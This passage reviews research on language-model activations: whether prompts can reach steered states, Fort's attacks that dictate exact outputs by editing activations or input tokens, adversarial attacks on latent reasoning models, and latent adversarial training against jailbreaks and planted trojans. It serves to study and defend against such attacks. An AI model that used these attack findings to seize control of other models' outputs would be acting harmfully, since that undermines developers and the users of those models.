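If the feed-forward layers use a smooth function such as GELU, h is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as sin x is zero only at isolated points. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by finding weights for which h is not zero. The probability that random starting weights make the two vectors equal is therefore zero, and the researchers proved that it remains zero after training.

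They also compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code, about five billion pairs in all. No pair matched in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors in the last layer were 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a match was 0.000001. This is consistent with the representational collapse that Barbero and colleagues found, because the vectors in that collapse become identical only through rounding, and only for long, repetitive prompts, which are rare in a random sample of text.

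Injectivity makes it possible to identify a prompt from its activations. A program by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 small. But the program can succeed only if a prompt produced the vectors. Similarly, doubling gives a different result for each whole number, but no whole number doubled gives 7. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a strictly invertible function must also be surjective, meaning that it reaches every possible output, and that typical language models are not invertible in this sense.

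Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, seem to prove the opposite. They show that a layer of the form

y = x + f(norm(x))

can produce every vector y. Normalisation keeps norm(x) within a fixed distance of zero, so f(norm(x)) is also bounded. In one dimension, suppose f(norm(x)) always lies between −1 and 1 and the target is y = 5. At x = 3 the output is at most 4, and at x = 7 it is at least 6. Because the layer is continuous, its output must equal 5 somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many dimensions.

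In this proof, x can be any vector, but a prompt can supply only vectors from the embedding table. So even if every activation has a matching input vector, some may have no matching prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that finding a matching input is computationally feasible.

Third, Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely produces states that no prompt can produce. They also proved that if a steering vector is chosen to match another prompt's activation at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next. They searched three open models for prompts that would reproduce steered activations and found none. Prompts built from the nearest tokens did not produce the steered responses either.

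However, the theorems rule out particular points, not whole regions, so a prompt that lands in the same stable region as a steered activation might still have the same effect. To find out whether text can reach a region, researchers have to look for prompts that cause the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations keep this question separate from what steering can do.

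### Control through activations and through text

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much control over a model's output an attacker gains by changing its activations directly. He calculated how to change the vectors of the first few tokens so that the model would produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. This attack requires access to the model's weights and the ability to replace its activations as it runs.

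An attacker who changed the vector of a single token could determine about 24 output tokens in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and about 120 in one with 1.4 billion, with half the attempts succeeding at those lengths. The number of output tokens the attacker could determine grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the vector. In most of the models, the attacker needed about 15 to 28 dimensions for each output token.

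Changing the input text gave much less control than changing vectors. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to determine one output token. One reason is that a token contains much less information than a vector. Choosing one of about 50,000 tokens takes 16 bits, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers contains 8,192 bits. Fort found that changing tokens and changing vectors were similarly effective for the same amount of information.

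Fort's contexts and targets were random, so this control required access to the activations but didn't depend on finding an unusual place in latent space. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Fort also notes that some systems insert vectors from images or retrieved documents directly among the text vectors. Someone who can change those sources may have finer control than a user who can only type.

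### Failure is easier to cause than a chosen answer

Making a model write a particular token is harder than just changing its next token, because any of about 50,000 other tokens would count as a change. In Fort's experiments with text, an attacker had to replace about 12 input tokens to produce one chosen output token, 17 to produce two and 33 to produce four.

A real attacker rarely needs exact wording, because many different sentences can give the same harmful information. But the answer has to be coherent and on the right subject, which is a much more specific result than just any error. In the study by Paim and colleagues, one model gave an unsafe answer on only one of ten tasks. It didn't refuse the other nine, but produced incoherent or nonsensical text, according to the study's results table. On those nine tasks the attackers did not get what they asked for, though such output is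 still a failure for a company that relies on the model.

Studies that measure a fall in accuracy therefore measure disruption. A wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, whatever the answer is.

### Models that reason in vectors

Many models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps as text. Latent reasoning models replace these steps with a small number of vectors, often about ten, which they feed back into themselves. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on mathematics problems and three on questions about images. The researchers added three or five tokens before each problem, or changed each image very slightly, without changing the right answer. They used the models' weights to find the most damaging changes.

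All eight models lost at least 80% of their original accuracy on the main test for their type, text or image. CODI, a text model, fell from 56% to 3.9% on GSM8K, a collection of mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI is based on, reasons in words and fell only from 41% to 25%. The contrast was smaller on the image questions, where the three latent reasoning models lost at least 91% of their accuracy and the ordinary model they are all based on lost 79%. On another set of mathematics problems, one text model lost 77%, slightly less than the 80% minimum on the main tests.

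Chen and colleagues attribute the text models' failures to brittle latent dynamics, meaning that a small change in the text can send the reasoning vectors off course. To test this, they swapped the reasoning vectors between the original and altered versions of each question. The table shows accuracy for three text models on GSM8K and for LVR, an image model, on its main test.

| Model | Original question, original vectors | Original question, altered vectors | Altered question, altered vectors | Altered question, original vectors |
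|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 27.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 25.3% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 25.7% |
| RoT | 24.3% | 23.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| LVR (images) | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The explanation fits CoLaR very well. Altered vectors ruined its answers to the original questions, and the original vectors restored almost all its accuracy on the altered questions. The vectors explain part of the damage in CODI but almost none in RoT, so the added text must cause RoT's errors mainly in some other way.

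The reasoning vectors made no difference to LVR, which still answered 72% of the original questions correctly when Chen and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros. The other two image models also depended little on theirs. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models settle on an answer before the latent reasoning begins and never correct it.

Some of the fragility also seems to come from what the models have learned about numbers. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 7.8% when the three added tokens could include numbers, but only to 26% when they couldn't. CODI and Llama 3.2 1B share the same underlying network but differ in their reasoning method and later training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference made CODI more fragile.

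### Training against changes to activations

Developers can try to make a model robust without knowing which inputs would cause it to fail. In latent adversarial training, a program looks for harmful changes to the activations and trains the model to answer correctly despite them:

min over θ, max over |δ| ≤ ε, of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here f is the part of the model before a chosen layer, g is the part after it, and y is the correct output for the input x. The program first finds the change δ, of length at most ε, that increases the error most. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error.

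Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs can't produce every internal state. They regard this as an advantage, because the training can cover failures for which nobody has found an input. The drawback is that some of the training may protect the model from states that never occur.

The baseline was ordinary adversarial training, which changed the pixels of images or the input embeddings of text. For an image classifier, latent training improved the balance between normal accuracy and robustness to new attacks by 68% more than the baseline did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only 1.1%.

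In Llama 2 7B, Casper and colleagues planted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular trigger words. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of both methods made the trojans more persistent. They add that the results depend on which layer they change, that there is no principled way to choose ε, and that they did not test jailbreaks.

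The search for harmful changes also takes a lot of computation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a set-up with 16 search steps for every four model updates, so the search accounts for about 80% of the steps. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) states that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

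Several methods from 2026 aim to reduce these drawbacks. *Latent Personality Alignment* trains on statements about personality instead of harmful requests, and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. In a similar method, described in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the program changes activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement, and the model learns to keep its original response despite the change. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and computation than training all of a model's parameters. A low-rank update takes less computation because it has fewer numbers to train. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 update has about 524,000 instead of 16.8 million.

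### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Latent adversarial training doesn't necessarily make a steep boundary more gradual. Suppose two prompts need different answers and their activations lie 10 units apart. If ε is 4, the model learns to keep its answer constant within 4 units of each prompt. The answer then has to change within the remaining 2 units, which makes the boundary five times as steep as it would be if the change were spread evenly over all 10. The training can still help, because it moves the boundary away from both prompts.

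If ε is 6, the two protected areas overlap, and no model can give the right answer throughout both. This may be one reason the method can make a model less useful, since a model needs the boundaries that reflect real differences in meaning.

An under-trained token needs a different repair because its vector may lie far outside the protected areas around ordinary activations, and training on text without the token may leave that vector unchanged. Developers can add training text that contains the token, as one team did for missing tab and line-ending tokens, or split the token into familiar ones, as in the repair that fixed about 85% of glitch tokens.

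More data is a less practical remedy for broad fragility, since the image models that Zimmerli and colleagues compared were only slightly more robust when trained on ten times as much data. Extra text also can't change a formula such as softmax, so where the architecture makes a long run of one token look like a single token, developers have to change how attention works or correct the neurons through which this causes a failure.

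The right remedy for the failures that Paim and colleagues report is still unknown. If safety training left out certain kinds of request, developers could add examples of them without changing the architecture. If the cause is a steep boundary close to real prompts, latent adversarial training might help. A control experiment with common text in place of rare text would be an easy first step towards choosing between these remedies.
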